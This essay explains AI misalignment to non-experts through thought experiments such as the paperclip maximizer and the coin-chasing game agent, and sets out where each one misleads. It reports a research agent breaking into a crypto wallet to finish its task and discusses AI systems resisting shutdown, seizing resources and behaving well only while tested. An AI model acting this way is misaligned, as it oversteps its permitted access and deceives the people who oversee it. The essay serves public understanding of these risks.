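# Thought experiments for explaining AI misalignment to non-experts, and how they misfire

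## What misalignment is and what an explanation has to get across

AI misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its makers or users did not intend. The term covers a chatbot that flatters people because flattery earned high ratings. It also covers the hypothetical case that worries many researchers most, in which a system far more capable than any human has goals incompatible with human survival. People who explain the idea to non-experts usually start with a story rather than a definition, most often one of a few that have circulated for years. The best known is about an AI built to make paperclips.

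That story was still the usual introduction in the autumn of 2026. IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing Us All* (2026) appeared on September 12 under a line saying that an AI need not be evil to destroy everyone, since some "might just want to make office equipment". The same day, a Greek technology site published Amprazis (2026), *Μια υπερ-έξυπνη AI που θέλει απλώς να φτιάχνει συνδετήρες* ("A super-smart AI that just wants to make paperclips"), which describes a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking) that comes to treat people as an obstacle to paperclip production or even as raw material for it. On September 23, an Associated Press article, ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), mentioned paper clip factories in its first sentence, alongside engineered disease and nuclear war.

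Retellings like these show clearly that harm does not require malice. Amprazis adds that it is enough for someone to give the AI a goal that fits badly with what humanity needs. But the word "give" is misleading, because nobody hands a current AI model its goals the way a foreman hands over a work order. A listener who pictures it that way will draw wrong conclusions later.

### How a current model comes to behave as it does

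A programmer who writes tax software types out the rules, such as which rate applies above a certain income. A large AI model instead learns to do tasks from data (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). The model is a network of simple calculating units. Each connection between two units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one affects the other. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the output is gibberish.

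The first stage of training a chatbot uses ordinary text. A program feeds the network a passage and holds back the next word, and the network produces a probability for every word that might follow. The program then calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct word. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The program uses calculus to find which way to nudge each weight to make the penalty slightly smaller, nudges them all, and repeats the process on more text, across trillions of words.

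In a later stage, the model writes whole answers or carries out whole tasks, and something scores the results: people comparing two answers, another model, or an automatic check such as whether code passes its tests. Researchers call the score a reward. The program again shifts the weights, this time to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

No one writes a line of code that states the model's goal. Developers write long descriptions of how a model should behave, and they train the model on these or place them before the user's question, but the descriptions affect its behavior through the same weights as everything else. The weights are billions of numbers stored in a file. Training produced these numbers because they scored well on the training cases, and an engineer cannot look in the file to find out what the model will pursue in a case that training didn't cover.

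Lay readers can pick this up quickly. Jeremy Williams, an environmental writer, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. In *Book review*, Williams (2026) reported that the book's account of AI as something "grown" explained machine learning in ways he had not entirely grasped before. He also took from the book that nobody can shape the behavior of something they don't understand, which is too strong. Training constantly shapes behavior, often into something close to what the developers intended, but it doesn't guarantee how a system will behave in situations unlike the ones it was trained on.

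### Outer and inner misalignment

Things can go wrong at two separate points. In outer misalignment, the goal or reward that the makers specified differs from what they wanted. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this "goal misspecification". Suppose a company trains a customer-service assistant and rewards it for every conversation that ends within two minutes. The company wants quick solutions and uses short conversations as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what it wants. An assistant that solves problems fast will score well, but so will one that is so unhelpful that customers give up. If training finds the unhelpful behavior first, it may reinforce that behavior even though the reward is applied exactly as written.

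In inner misalignment, a system learns a different goal from the one its makers specified, which can happen even if they specified it perfectly. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and has to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes experiments in which the coin was worth 10 points and everything else was worth 0, so the reward matched the intention. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the trained system often ran past it to the end of the level. The system had learned something closer to "move right" than to "get the coin", and the researchers could not have distinguished the two from its score while the coin stayed at the right-hand end.

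Another team replicated the result and also found a remedy, at least in a game this simple. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over just the last fifth of each level went on to find coins anywhere. The original agent didn't ignore the coin entirely, either. It missed the coin less often than an agent blind to it would have, so "it learned to move right" is a slight simplification, though a fair one for a lay audience.

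Either failure alone is enough to cause misalignment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes this point and adds that both can happen in the same system, when developers specify the goal imperfectly and what the system learns then carries over badly to new situations. In a large model, it can be hard to tell afterward which of the two occurred.

An explainer does not need the technical names, and may do better without them. In *Public engagement with AI*, a University of Nottingham blog post, Nerlich (2025) wrote that lay people like herself may hear "AI alignment" and think of systems that are good or safe in some general sense, while researchers often mean very specific technical problems. She found that talk of inner and outer alignment sounds like "esoteric philosophy" to an outsider. An explainer can easily put the difference in ordinary words by saying that the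 makers sometimes ask for the wrong thing, and sometimes ask for the right thing but get something else.

### The five claims

Before choosing a story, an explainer has to decide what it is supposed to show. The case for worrying about misalignment contains at least five claims, and a listener can accept one while rejecting its neighbor:

- A stated goal can leave out what matters.
- Training can produce a goal other than the stated one.
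- A system can understand what people want without acting on it.
- Many different goals give a system a reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources.
- A much more capable agent could end up in control.

Other writers divide the argument differently. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky and Soares lead, begins with the claim that AI progress will not stop at the human level and ends with a call for policy. A single heading in between covers the claim that superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. For teaching, it helps to keep the customer-service assistant and the coin separate, because the reply "then specify the goal properly" answers the first example but not the second.

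An example of understanding without acting on it comes from October 2026. *AI Agent Hacked Into Crypto Wallet and Stole Funds, OpenAI Says* (Wright, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI research model was told to update the software of a crypto trading app. When it hit an obstacle, it broke into someone's crypto wallet without permission and withdrew the funds it needed to finish the job. It had questioned the ethics of doing this before going ahead, so ignorance that anyone might object is a poor explanation. One incident is little evidence of how often models behave this way, but it is enough to show that a model can recognize a possible objection and act anyway.

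Many people find this hard to accept about very intelligent systems because they expect intelligence to bring good values. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Franzen (2026) says his main reason is that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. A reader commenting on the Oxford University Press blog called the paperclip goal "nonsensical", arguing that no superhuman intelligence would have it.

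The orthogonality thesis is the reply to this expectation. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so having a silly goal does not make an agent less intelligent. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also considers that there may be objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, and replies that a system could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, starting with an argument that superintelligent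 agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. These arguments concern only what is possible. They do not show that training will produce a bad goal, and Bostrom notes that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen one. Franzen could accept the whole thesis and still expect systems trained on human writing to care about humans, but he would need some reason other than their intelligence.

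The claim about shutdown and resources is called instrumental convergence. Avoiding shutdown and gaining resources are useful intermediate steps toward very different final goals, because a system that is switched off or has no computing power can complete few tasks of any kind.

The last claim, control, is probably the hardest of the five to picture. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it and its competitors were acting irresponsibly, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", as ABC News reported. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, it judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this. The 2025 edition had distinguished an active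 form, in which systems undermine human control, from a passive one, in which people hand over important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast to oversee properly. The paperclip story shows only the active form. Unlike the other claims, control also depends on a premise about capability, and Franzen contests that premise too because he expects humanity to have comparably powerful AIs on its own side.

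### Misreading and dismissal

A story can fail with a listener in two ways, which need different fixes. In a misreading, the listener draws a lesson the teller did not intend. In a dismissal, the listener rejects the claim because of the story's form, for example because it sounds like science fiction or a fairy tale.

Williams read the book with some care and liked a good deal of it, but his review clearly misreads the argument that a superintelligence would take the Earth's resources. He objects that maximizing consumption may be the default setting of American capitalism, but that a superintelligence need not share "that drive". The argument assumes only that resources are useful for most things an agent might be doing, not that the agent has a drive to consume them. Bostrom compares this to filling out tax returns, which most people with other plans have a reason to do, though nobody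 would say they have a drive to do it.

Sometimes the misreading is already in the published text. In December 2026, the website Live Science published *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026), an extract from a book by Toby Walsh. The site's summary of the piece traced the danger to "a poorly thought out prompt". A reader who stops there will conclude that the remedy is to write prompts more carefully.

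Some people dismiss the extinction arguments. In the Associated Press article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, said that they do not hold water, that they are "sci-fi" and that they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". He is an expert, so unfamiliarity with computers does not explain his reaction, but in these remarks he does not identify which step in the argument fails. *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026), an essay by Erik Larson in Engelsberg Ideas, states that such thought experiments reveal less about AI than about our own intuitions and fears. Williams was also dismissive at first. He found the book's title so hyperbolic that he left a free copy unread until people he respected had recommended it.

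When a listener misreads a thought experiment, the explainer can find the step in the argument they got wrong and correct it, for example by saying "it has no appetite for resources, they are just useful to it". There is no such step to correct if the listener dismissed the scenario before considering the argument, and more vivid detail may only add to what put them off. This advice is reasoned from a handful of published reactions, which do not show how common either failure is among ordinary listeners.

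Agreement doesn't show that an explanation has worked, either. Franzen cites a September 2026 survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, with about 2,300 responses, in which 64 percent thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. He notes that critics have accused the firm of asking leading questions in its AI polling. Even if the figure is accurate, it would include people who fear a greedy machine as well as people who have followed the argument about the coin.

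Some people reject the argument without misreading it or dismissing it in this sense. Franzen understands the claim that intelligence does not guarantee good values but denies it, so he should get a counterargument. The science writer Philip Ball objects to the people telling the stories. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*, October 2026), he complains that the press let people from the AI industry set the terms of the debate and hardly asked where their claims came from. An explainer who works for an AI company will meet that objection whichever story they pick.

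## Choosing an illustration and knowing what an analogy can show

An explainer can choose an illustration in five steps: name the claim it has to support, find out what the audience already pictures, match each part of the story to a part of the AI case, list what does not carry over, and try a comparison that supports the opposite conclusion. The third and fourth steps come from ordinary science teaching. The *Science Teaching Series* from California State University, Northridge, recommends Teaching with Analogies, in which the teacher introduces the new idea, reviews the familiar one, identifies the relevant features of each, maps the similarities, points out the limits, and then draws conclusions.

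A teacher who compares the heart to a pump can check the comparison against a real heart. Nobody has a superintelligence to check a story against, so listeners can easily mistake the story for evidence. Trying a comparison that suggests the opposite conclusion guards against that.

### Starting from the claim

The listener's doubt usually shows which claim needs support. Someone who says "we would just switch it off" doubts that a system would have any reason to avoid shutdown. The example of the coffee-fetching robot gives a reason, since the robot can't fetch coffee once somebody has switched it off. The story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, doesn't address this doubt because it is about what a wish leaves out. Another listener may accept the claims about goals but not see how software could gain power over people. That person needs an illustration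 of control, such as gorillas, whose survival now depends largely on human decisions.

The paperclip maximizer combines three claims: an AI's goal leaves out human life, the AI has a reason to gain resources, and it is capable enough to take them. This is efficient when a listener accepts the example, but when a listener rejects it, the explainer has to ask which claim they doubt.

### What the audience already pictures

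Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults to name the first type of AI that came to mind (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 percent, while robots and science fiction together made up 8 percent. Fewer than 0.5 percent named AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Most classic misalignment stories are about an agent, so an explainer who opens with a machine taking over factories skips a step for a listener who is thinking of a chatbot. It helps to say first that companies now give AI systems tasks to carry out, and that one such system broke into a crypto wallet to finish its task.

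Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected fuller descriptions by asking 12,933 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" with the best metaphor for how AI works. They recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, in twelve monthly rounds between May 2023 and August 2024. They removed unusable answers, including some that resembled ChatGPT's, which left 11,790 metaphors. Software sorted most of these by meaning into 50 clusters, which the team merged by hand into 20 dominant metaphors.

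The most common comparisons were to a tool such as a calculator (10 percent), a brain (10 percent) and a search engine (9 percent), followed by an assistant (8 percent), a robot (8 percent) and a computer (7 percent). Genies and other mystical beings made up 4 percent, and animals 2 percent. One participant compared AI to a tame wolf, "really cool" but potentially dangerous.

Over the period, the share of metaphors that treated AI as human-like rose by 34 percent and their average warmth rose by 41 percent, while competence fell by 8 percent. "Teacher", "friend" and "assistant" became more common, and "computer" and "search engine" less so. The figures measure wording, and a language model scored human-likeness by estimating whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" therefore counts as human-like even if the person who wrote it doesn't think AI resembles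 a person. Each round also used a new sample of people, so the figures don't show whether any individual changed their mind.

Cheng and colleagues found that people who chose a genie were mostly thinking of its marvelous abilities. So a listener who agrees that AI is like a genie may be picturing a helper, when the explainer meant a wish that goes wrong. However, their question asked how AI works, which gave people no particular reason to mention danger.

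Open-ended questions about feelings bring out more worry. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies transcribed and sorted spoken answers that 1,087 US adults gave between March 23 and April 3. When asked broadly how they felt about AI, the largest group, 33 percent, were "concerned but mixed". Their most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss, and misinformation and deepfakes. A few people said, unprompted, that even AI's builders don't seem to feel in control.

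Most of these worries are about harm done by a person or a company. A 52-year-old man in Ohio told the pollsters that AI could be very dangerous "in the wrong hands". Misuse is a real danger, but it isn't misalignment, and a listener who expects a story about misuse may look for a villain. The explainer can prevent this by saying early that everyone in the story means well.

The poll also gives reason to doubt that concrete examples always make people more worried. Respondents leaned against AI in war when asked about it generally, but when interviewers described the US military using AI to identify targets in Iran, more supported this than opposed it. Slingshot Strategies attributed the difference to a distinction between AI as an analytical tool and AI as a decision-maker. But the interviewers also told respondents that AI had made a faster pace possible, so that favorable detail may have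 mattered as much as the concreteness.

### Matching the parts and finding the gaps

Listeners often fail to connect a story with the problem it is meant to explain. *Teaching by Analogy* (Gray and Holyoak, 2021) describes a classic experiment by Gick and Holyoak that used a puzzle in which a doctor has to destroy a tumor with rays, but rays strong enough to do it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. Before seeing the puzzle, some participants read a story, in what seemed to be a separate task, about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down different roads at the same time. The same idea solves the puzzle, since the doctor can aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. Most people who had read the story didn't use it until the experimenters hinted that it might help.

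An explainer should state explicitly how the familiar case matches the new one. BOLD's *How can analogies promote learning?*, an article for educators, suggests keeping both ideas in view at once and repeats Gray and Holyoak's advice to point out where the analogy fails. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* describes a table that the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed for setting out the match, with the familiar case in one column and the new one in the other. Hesse called the links across the columns horizontal relations and the links between properties within a column vertical relations.

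Here is such a table for a comparison that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made in an interview. People sometimes raise a baby chimpanzee that seems charming and well trained but may still maul them as an adult.

| Raising a chimpanzee | Training an AI model | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| The keeper raises it from infancy | A company trains the model | Only part. The infant has inherited tendencies, while a model starts from more or less random weights |
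| It is gentle while small | The model behaves well in tests | The warning that good behavior in a weak position may not last |
| It grows stronger than its keeper | Later models may be more capable than the people overseeing them | Only if capabilities rise that far. Companies also train new models, whereas the chimpanzee is one animal growing up |
| It attacks because of tendencies that its species evolved in the wild | No counterpart | Nothing. The explainer has to supply another cause |

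The last row matters most because it contains the vertical relation, which here is the reason a gentle infant becomes a dangerous adult. AI models have no wild ancestors, but they could still turn out badly because they learned the wrong goal, as the game-playing system did when it learned to run to the end of the level instead of getting the coin. An explainer who uses the chimpanzee should add that reason, or listeners will suppose that every AI has a hidden animal nature.

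Stories about creatures may bring in other unwanted ideas too. *Improving University Life Science Instruction with Analogies* examined teaching plans by 75 graduate teaching assistants and found that some analogies relied on human-like reasoning that the plans didn't address. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 470 participants watched either a video of about five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. They then rated how far such models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. Only the companion video raised the ratings, and the result held in a second study with 604 people. None of the videos was about misalignment, but the result is a reason to say explicitly that a comparison with an animal doesn't depend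 on the AI having feelings.

### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) asks why Cotra compared AI to a pet chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. He accepts that the chimpanzee analogy shows that misalignment is logically possible, but he sees no strong reason to prefer it to the dog as a picture of what AI will probably be like. He suspects that people choose such comparisons for the image they call up. He has the same complaint about the comparison with human evolution.

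Barnett separates three uses of an analogy: to explain an unfamiliar concept, to give someone a mental picture, or to serve as an example from a class of similar cases that could show how often something happens. He thinks analogies of the first two kinds are generally bad arguments, even when they explain well. The third kind is weak until someone has looked for all the relevant cases, including the inconvenient ones. For instance, to estimate how often animals raised by people turn on them, one would have to count dogs and horses along with chimpanzees, and then argue that AI belongs in that class. Barnett concludes that people should largely stop relying on analogies and argue directly about how AI systems work.

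He bases his claim that listeners mistake possibility for likelihood on debates he has observed, and reports no measurements. The nearest experimental evidence concerns whole texts. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about severe risks from AI, one of which likened AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Their views changed substantially in a single sitting. Human-like wording made little difference among the study's other 718 readers, who got neutral explanatory articles. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the nuclear comparison from that of the warnings around it, or test whether anyone understood misalignment better.

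Readers of Barnett's post objected that most people aren't comfortable with purely abstract argument and need something concrete. They also argued that if people who worry about AI give up analogies, the public will hear only the other side's, such as the remark that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and never took over the world. These are good reasons to keep analogies for teaching, which Barnett allows, but they don't make analogies better evidence.

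Instead of comparing future AIs to aliens or chimpanzees, Barnett expects them to be trained on human data, fluent in human languages, and inspected and selected by people to fill human-shaped roles. He calls this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. A critic objected that extrapolation is also reasoning by likeness, since it assumes that future systems will resemble today's in the ways that matter, and someone has to judge which trends to extend and how. The critic is right about the form of the reasoning, but today's models are a better comparison than aliens or chimpanzees because they are the forerunners of later ones and researchers can run experiments on them. Even so, evidence from a chatbot that answers questions may be a poor guide to a system that works unsupervised for weeks.

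Others objected that a comparison is fair whenever it makes a specific point and the resemblance holds on that point, whatever it compares AI to. Future AI may resemble an alien in one respect and a dog in another. Barnett answered that people don't apply this standard evenly. In his experience, people in AI safety circles challenge him far more when he compares AI to domesticated animals than when he compares it to aliens.

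Philosophers have long distinguished strong analogies from weak ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, engineers predict stresses in a planned structure from water flowing through pipes, which works because equations of the same mathematical form govern both. The weakest analogies establish only minimal plausibility. Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with domestic breeding, together with what was known of the struggle for existence and of variation, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He described the test as whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts, and he thought it did. The encyclopedia notes that some scholars dispute this reading of his method.

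No shared equations describe both chimpanzees and neural networks, so the comparison belongs near the weak end. Barnett's point about likelihood therefore still holds after the replies, but his advice to largely give up analogies does not. One good example is enough to answer a listener who says that a well-behaved system could never turn dangerous, but hand-picked examples can't show how probable that is, however many there are. An explainer can say, "This shows that it could happen. How likely it is depends on how these systems are trained and tested."

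The golden retriever is still a useful example, because asking why it differs from the chimpanzee leads to a better question. People bred dogs, but not chimpanzees, over many generations for how they behave around humans. Developers also select for good behavior when they train a model. An audience needs to know whether that selection produces a system with the intended goals or one that merely behaves well in the situations its trainers checked. Researchers can investigate that, as they did on a small scale by moving the coin.

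### Why the comparison matters for policy

Lawmakers and judges also reason by comparison, and their choice of comparison can determine which rules apply. Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, with notes on what each emphasizes to policymakers. Calling AI a tool directs attention to reliability and engineering, calling it an "optimization process" to the danger of pursuing the wrong target, and calling it "alien" to incomprehensibility and deception. If regulators treat an AI system as a product, existing product-safety law seems to fit, but it doesn't address risks that arise while a company is still developing the system.

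Some of these comparisons have already reached the courts. Artists suing the makers of image generators called the systems sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of their training pictures. Opponents answered that the models keep no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. A court that accepted the inspector comparison would be less likely to find infringement. Under US law, a company might escape liability for a chatbot's false statements if a court treats the chatbot as a search engine rather than a provider of content. Maas writes that in some sense an analogy can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. The collage comparison is hard to reconcile with that view because it includes a factual claim about what the models store.

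The effect has limits. The survey cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended more policing and punishment than people who read about it as a "virus", but most people in both groups preferred those measures. Nobody has run a comparable test on all 55 AI analogies, and the survey's account of what each one emphasizes is largely interpretation.

A poorly chosen analogy for misalignment can lead people to try to fix the wrong stage. A legislator who concludes from King Midas that the danger lies in careless instructions will think first of teaching users to give better ones. Understanding that a system can learn a goal nobody specified would give the legislator a reason to ask how companies train and test their models before release.

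### Which story supports which claim

The right-hand column below lists the wrong conclusion that audiences could most easily draw from each story. The entries are based on published reactions and the structure of the stories, because nobody has counted how often audiences draw these conclusions.

| Story | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip maximizer:** an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses up everything, including people | Many different goals give a system a reason to gain resources | AI will probably have one absurd goal that somebody typed in |
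| **King Midas:** his wish for a golden touch turns his food to gold | A stated goal can leave out what matters | More careful wording would solve the problem |
| **Sorcerer's apprentice:** he enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop | A stated goal can leave out when to stop | An expert will know the spell that stops it |
| **Evolution and contraception:** natural selection favored having offspring, and produced people who use birth control | Training can produce a goal other than the stated one, and understanding the original aim need not lead anyone to adopt it | AI training will probably fail in the same way |
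| **Coffee-fetching robot:** it can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off | Many different goals give a system a reason to avoid shutdown | Machines have a survival instinct or fear death |
| **Gorillas:** their future depends on humans, who are more capable | A much more capable agent could end up in control | A capable AI would be hostile, or is certain to take over |
| **Boat-racing game:** an AI player circles to collect points and never finishes the race | Scoring well on a proxy can miss what the makers wanted | The AI knew that it was cheating |
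| **The coin:** a game-playing system runs past the coin it was rewarded for reaching | Training can produce a goal other than the stated one | A better-chosen reward would have prevented it |

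## The paperclip maximizer and its two versions

The earliest known written mentions of the paperclip story date from 2003. On March 11, Eliezer Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips in a message to the Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in future technology. That summer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same example in a paper for a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, and had posted the paper on his website by August 5.

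Yudkowsky mentioned the idea only in passing and did not say where the goal would come from. He wrote that the hostile AIs he was worried about would have only one of the qualities under discussion, "pure computational intelligence", and would devote it to making an infinite number of paperclips. He added that if this looks stupid to us, it is because we judge it with our full moral equipment.

Bostrom used paperclips twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He first gave them as an example of a "completely arbitrary" goal, to show that an artificial mind need not have human motives. A superintelligence could have such a goal and resist every attempt to change it. Later in the paper, he suggested that this could happen if a well-meaning team of programmers made "a big mistake in designing its goal system". The AI would then turn the Earth, and then more and more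 of space, into paperclip factories.

Neither man described anyone asking for paperclips. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could help with bad wording, since people could ask it to work out what they meant. But he ended the passage by warning that we should be careful what we wish for, because we might get it, which sounds like a story about a badly phrased wish.

It is uncertain who thought of the example first. Yudkowsky believes he described it in an earlier message, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. Searches of the mailing-list archives have found nothing from before March 2003. Bostrom may have written his paper months before the conference.

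### An order obeyed too well, or a goal nobody chose

In the version most people know, the owner of a paperclip factory tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible. When the AI runs out of wire, it uses cars and buildings, and eventually people. The owner gets what he asked for but not what he wanted, so this is outer misalignment.

In the other version, researchers train a powerful AI for some sensible purpose other than making paperclips, but training leaves it with a goal they did not choose, which is called inner misalignment. The AI ends up valuing a worthless pattern above all else, such as a tiny molecular shape that looks a bit like a paperclip.

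From there, the two stories are the same. In a summary that Econlib (2016) quoted, Yudkowsky explained that a paperclip maximizer doesn't hate you, but you are made of atoms it could use, so it would make fewer paperclips if it left you alive.

Yudkowsky says that he meant the second version all along. In a podcast interview published in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), he recalled answering someone who thought that humans shouldn't stand in the way of smarter beings, because whatever those beings created would be worthwhile. He replied that a superintelligence might have a "randomly rolled utility function", meaning an arbitrary rule for ranking outcomes, and that the highest-ranked outcome might be tiny paperclip shapes. The paperclips stood for something that would be worthless even to a very broad-minded observer. He complained that people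 had distorted the story as they retold it. He said that the first truly general AI would come from a research lab, not from a paperclip factory whose software became intelligent.

That recollection came fifteen years later. The March 2003 message is consistent with it but mentions neither training nor molecules, and Bostrom's example, in which programmers design the goal system badly, is closer to outer misalignment. An explainer therefore shouldn't tell people that the factory version is simply a misquotation. A better reason to prefer the second version is that companies train today's AI models and don't write their goals by hand.

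### How the factory version spread

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains both versions. In one passage, which also ran as Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014), he writes that there is "nothing paradoxical" about an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to maximize the number of paperclips. Elsewhere in the book, he describes an AI that manages a factory and whose final goal is to maximize paperclip production.

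Many popular retellings have followed the factory version. In 2015 Tim Urban's blog Wait But Why told millions of readers about Turry, a robotic arm whose makers want it to write as many friendly handwritten notes as it can. Turry ends up killing everyone so that it can keep writing them. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, used a stamp collector who builds a machine to get him as many stamps as possible, an idea Miles took from a blog post by Nate Soares. In both stories a person sets the goal that later causes the disaster.

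A December 2022 column in Quanta Magazine likewise asked readers to imagine "giving a superintelligent AI the goal" of making paperclips. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Arun calls it a thought experiment about "poorly specified" AI. A 2016 Economist article, reposted by Innovation Toronto as *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, came closer to Bostrom's point. It admitted that the scenario looks silly and explained that it is meant to show that AIs need not have human-like motives.

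On October 27, 2022, Yudkowsky returned to the subject on Twitter, calling the usual reading "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and its lesson "false and not valuable". One reader wrote that this made them question their sanity, since they had seen the example used that way almost everywhere.

It is too strong to call the lesson "false" if it is only that a badly chosen goal can do harm. The customer-service assistant that drives callers away to keep conversations short is a fair example. But it is false to conclude that a well-chosen goal would be enough, because training may not produce the goal the makers chose.

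By April 2023, the online forum LessWrong had renamed its encyclopedia entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. A historical note in the entry explains that many people had taken the story to be about an AI instructed to make paperclips, whereas Yudkowsky says he meant an AI whose makers gave it some other goal. The edit history of the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer* shows that the credit for the idea changed too. An older version named Bostrom as the first to describe it, a later one referred to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and the newest credits Yudkowsky's mailing-list message.

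Some users objected that the new name describes a different idea. They saw the paperclip maximizer as a good beginner's story about an AI that does what you tell it, and the squiggle maximizer as a theory about what a misaligned superintelligence would eventually do with the universe. One of them asked where anyone had argued that molecular squiggles were a more likely outcome than paperclips. The objection is sound, and the renamed entry still mixes the two ideas. It concludes that a safe AI would have to be "programmed explicitly with human values" or with the ability to infer them, which suggests that programmers write an AI's goals by hand. The new name is also worse for a lay audience, who won't know what a molecular squiggle is. It is easier to keep the paperclips and change how the AI comes to value them.

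### "Nobody would build such a thing"

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes this objection in remarks that appear in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*. He says that a machine obsessed with paperclips is "unlike anything a technologically sophisticated society would ever invent and empower".

Yudkowsky agrees that nobody would build a paperclip maximizer on purpose. He told Harris that the people at Google are not dumb enough to build an AI and order it to make paperclips, and that plots of this kind come from screenwriters who need somebody to be stupid. The old encyclopedia entry gave this unlikelihood as one reason for choosing paperclips. The worry is that developers will aim for one goal and get another. For example, researchers rewarded a game-playing system for reaching a coin and unintentionally got one that ran past it.

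Pinker's argument about testing is harder to answer. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (Pinker, 2019), he points out that engineers test technology before they rely on it. He credits modern societies' safety culture with cutting death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents by more than 95 percent from their peaks. An AI that openly pursued paperclips would surely fail its tests.

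Yudkowsky answers that a sufficiently capable AI would not be so open. If it can work out how humans behave, he argues, it will realize that they give more resources to a system they believe is nice. It would then have a reason to behave well under observation, whatever its goal. This makes good test results less reassuring as systems become more capable, but not worthless. Developers need experiments, not the paperclip story, to find out how well they can detect such behavior.

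### "A machine that clever would not be that stupid"

Pinker calls the paperclip scenario and others like it "self-refuting" because they require an AI brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet foolish enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He thinks intelligence includes the ability to interpret what a speaker means and to choose well between conflicting goals, so engineers couldn't forget to install these abilities.

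This is a strong objection to the factory version, because an AI that could outwit humanity would know that the factory owner didn't want to be turned into paperclips. The objection is much weaker against the second version, in which the AI understands what people want but values something else.

Pinker nearly concedes the point in the same essay. To explain why a smart robot wouldn't automatically want to dominate us, he writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." By the same reasoning, a smart robot wouldn't automatically want us to flourish. He could answer that an intelligent system balances its goals sensibly, but it can balance only the goals it has, and human survival might not be one of them.

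People were already arguing about this in 2004. In a mailing-list exchange, *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, one participant suggested that an AI that thought about what paper clips are for might switch to plastic ones, then to report covers, and then abandon paper for magnetic media. Another asked why any of that would matter to "a mind that only wants paperclips". The AI in the story wants the clips themselves, whereas people want them to hold papers together and will drop them when something better comes along.

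A comparison from Yudkowsky's interview may help listeners who still find this absurd. Suppose a being from another dimension offered humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip we made. We would become extremely good at making paperclips, and we wouldn't forget to harvest food or do scientific research. So an intelligent agent could make paperclips on a vast scale. Unlike a paperclip maximizer, though, we would be making them for the payment.

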